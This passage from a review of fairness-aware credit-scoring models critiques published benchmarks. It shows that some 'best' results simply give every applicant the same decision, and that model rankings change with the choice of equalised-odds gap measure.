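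Some of their best results are close to what they would get by giving every applicant the same decision. In a simulation where 17% of applicants default, they single out a combination of methods with an accuracy of 0.83 and a separation score of zero. Approving everyone would give the same two figures. On the German data, they highlight a combination of the prejudice remover and Platt scaling with a separation score of 0.03, compared with 0.27 and 0.11 for the two methods separately. Its accuracy was 0.37, while refusing everyone would give 0.30, since 30% of these applicants default.

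No other gap measure would have detected these cases. For models that do distinguish between applicants, the choice of measure could change the ranking, because the corrected and misprinted formulas respond to different faults.

#### A benchmark with absolute gaps

*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) compared six fairness methods with four ordinary models on five credit data sets, with sex as the protected attribute. It measured equalised odds as the sum of the absolute FPR and TPR gaps, and also reported each gap separately, so readers can calculate other measures.

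They consider AdaFair the best method overall. AdaFair trains a series of simple classifiers, reweighting each person according to the errors and unfairness of the series so far. It was the most accurate model on three of the data sets. They also praise it for the best result on six of nine measures on the PAKDD loans, but its balanced accuracy there was exactly 0.5 and both gaps were zero, so it had evidently given everyone the same answer. On the German data, an ordinary naive Bayes classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for AdaFair.

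The German results also show that the ranking depends on the measure:

- The sum of the absolute gaps is 0.18 for an ordinary decision tree and 0.20 for Agarwal and colleagues' method, so the tree looks fairer. But the tree's larger gap is 16 points, compared with 11 for the other model, so the worst-case gap reverses the order.
- The sum is 0.16 for naive Bayes and 0.13 for a neural network, so the network looks fairer. But naive Bayes approved men and women at almost the same rate, so its FPR gap of 10 points and TPR gap of 6 points almost certainly have opposite signs. Its SP is then about 0.02, while the network's is at least 0.03.

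All of these differences are small for a single test set of 300 people, including only about 33 women who defaulted. A different random split of the data could reverse the order.

The equalised odds method again had mixed results. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues applied it to each of the four ordinary models. On the two smallest data sets, with 678 and 1,000 people, it increased the sum of the gaps in five of eight cases and never reduced it. On the three larger ones it reduced the sum in six of twelve cases, most strikingly from 0.13 to 0.02 for a neural network on the PAKDD loans. The method may need a lot of data to estimate each group's error rates, but that would not explain why SP rose on two of the larger data sets in Kozodoi and colleagues' results.

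#### Work from 2026

More recently, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues linked applicants in a graph and pulled the predictions of connected people closer together. In a simulation, connecting each person to the most similar others reduced the differences between similar people's predictions by about a third, but did not reduce the differences between groups. The paper contains the misprinted formula, so its separation scores may not be comparable with those in Kozodoi and colleagues' benchmark.

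The credit-risk model *findr* (2026) avoids the choice between ways of averaging F and T at a single cut-off, because its training penalty compares the groups' whole score distributions, separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. A penalty of zero would mean that separation holds at every cut-off. Models ranked by this penalty could still rank differently once the lender sets a cut-off, because one model's small overall difference may lie mostly near the cut-off, where it affects decisions, while another's larger difference may lie among applicants the lender would approve anyway.
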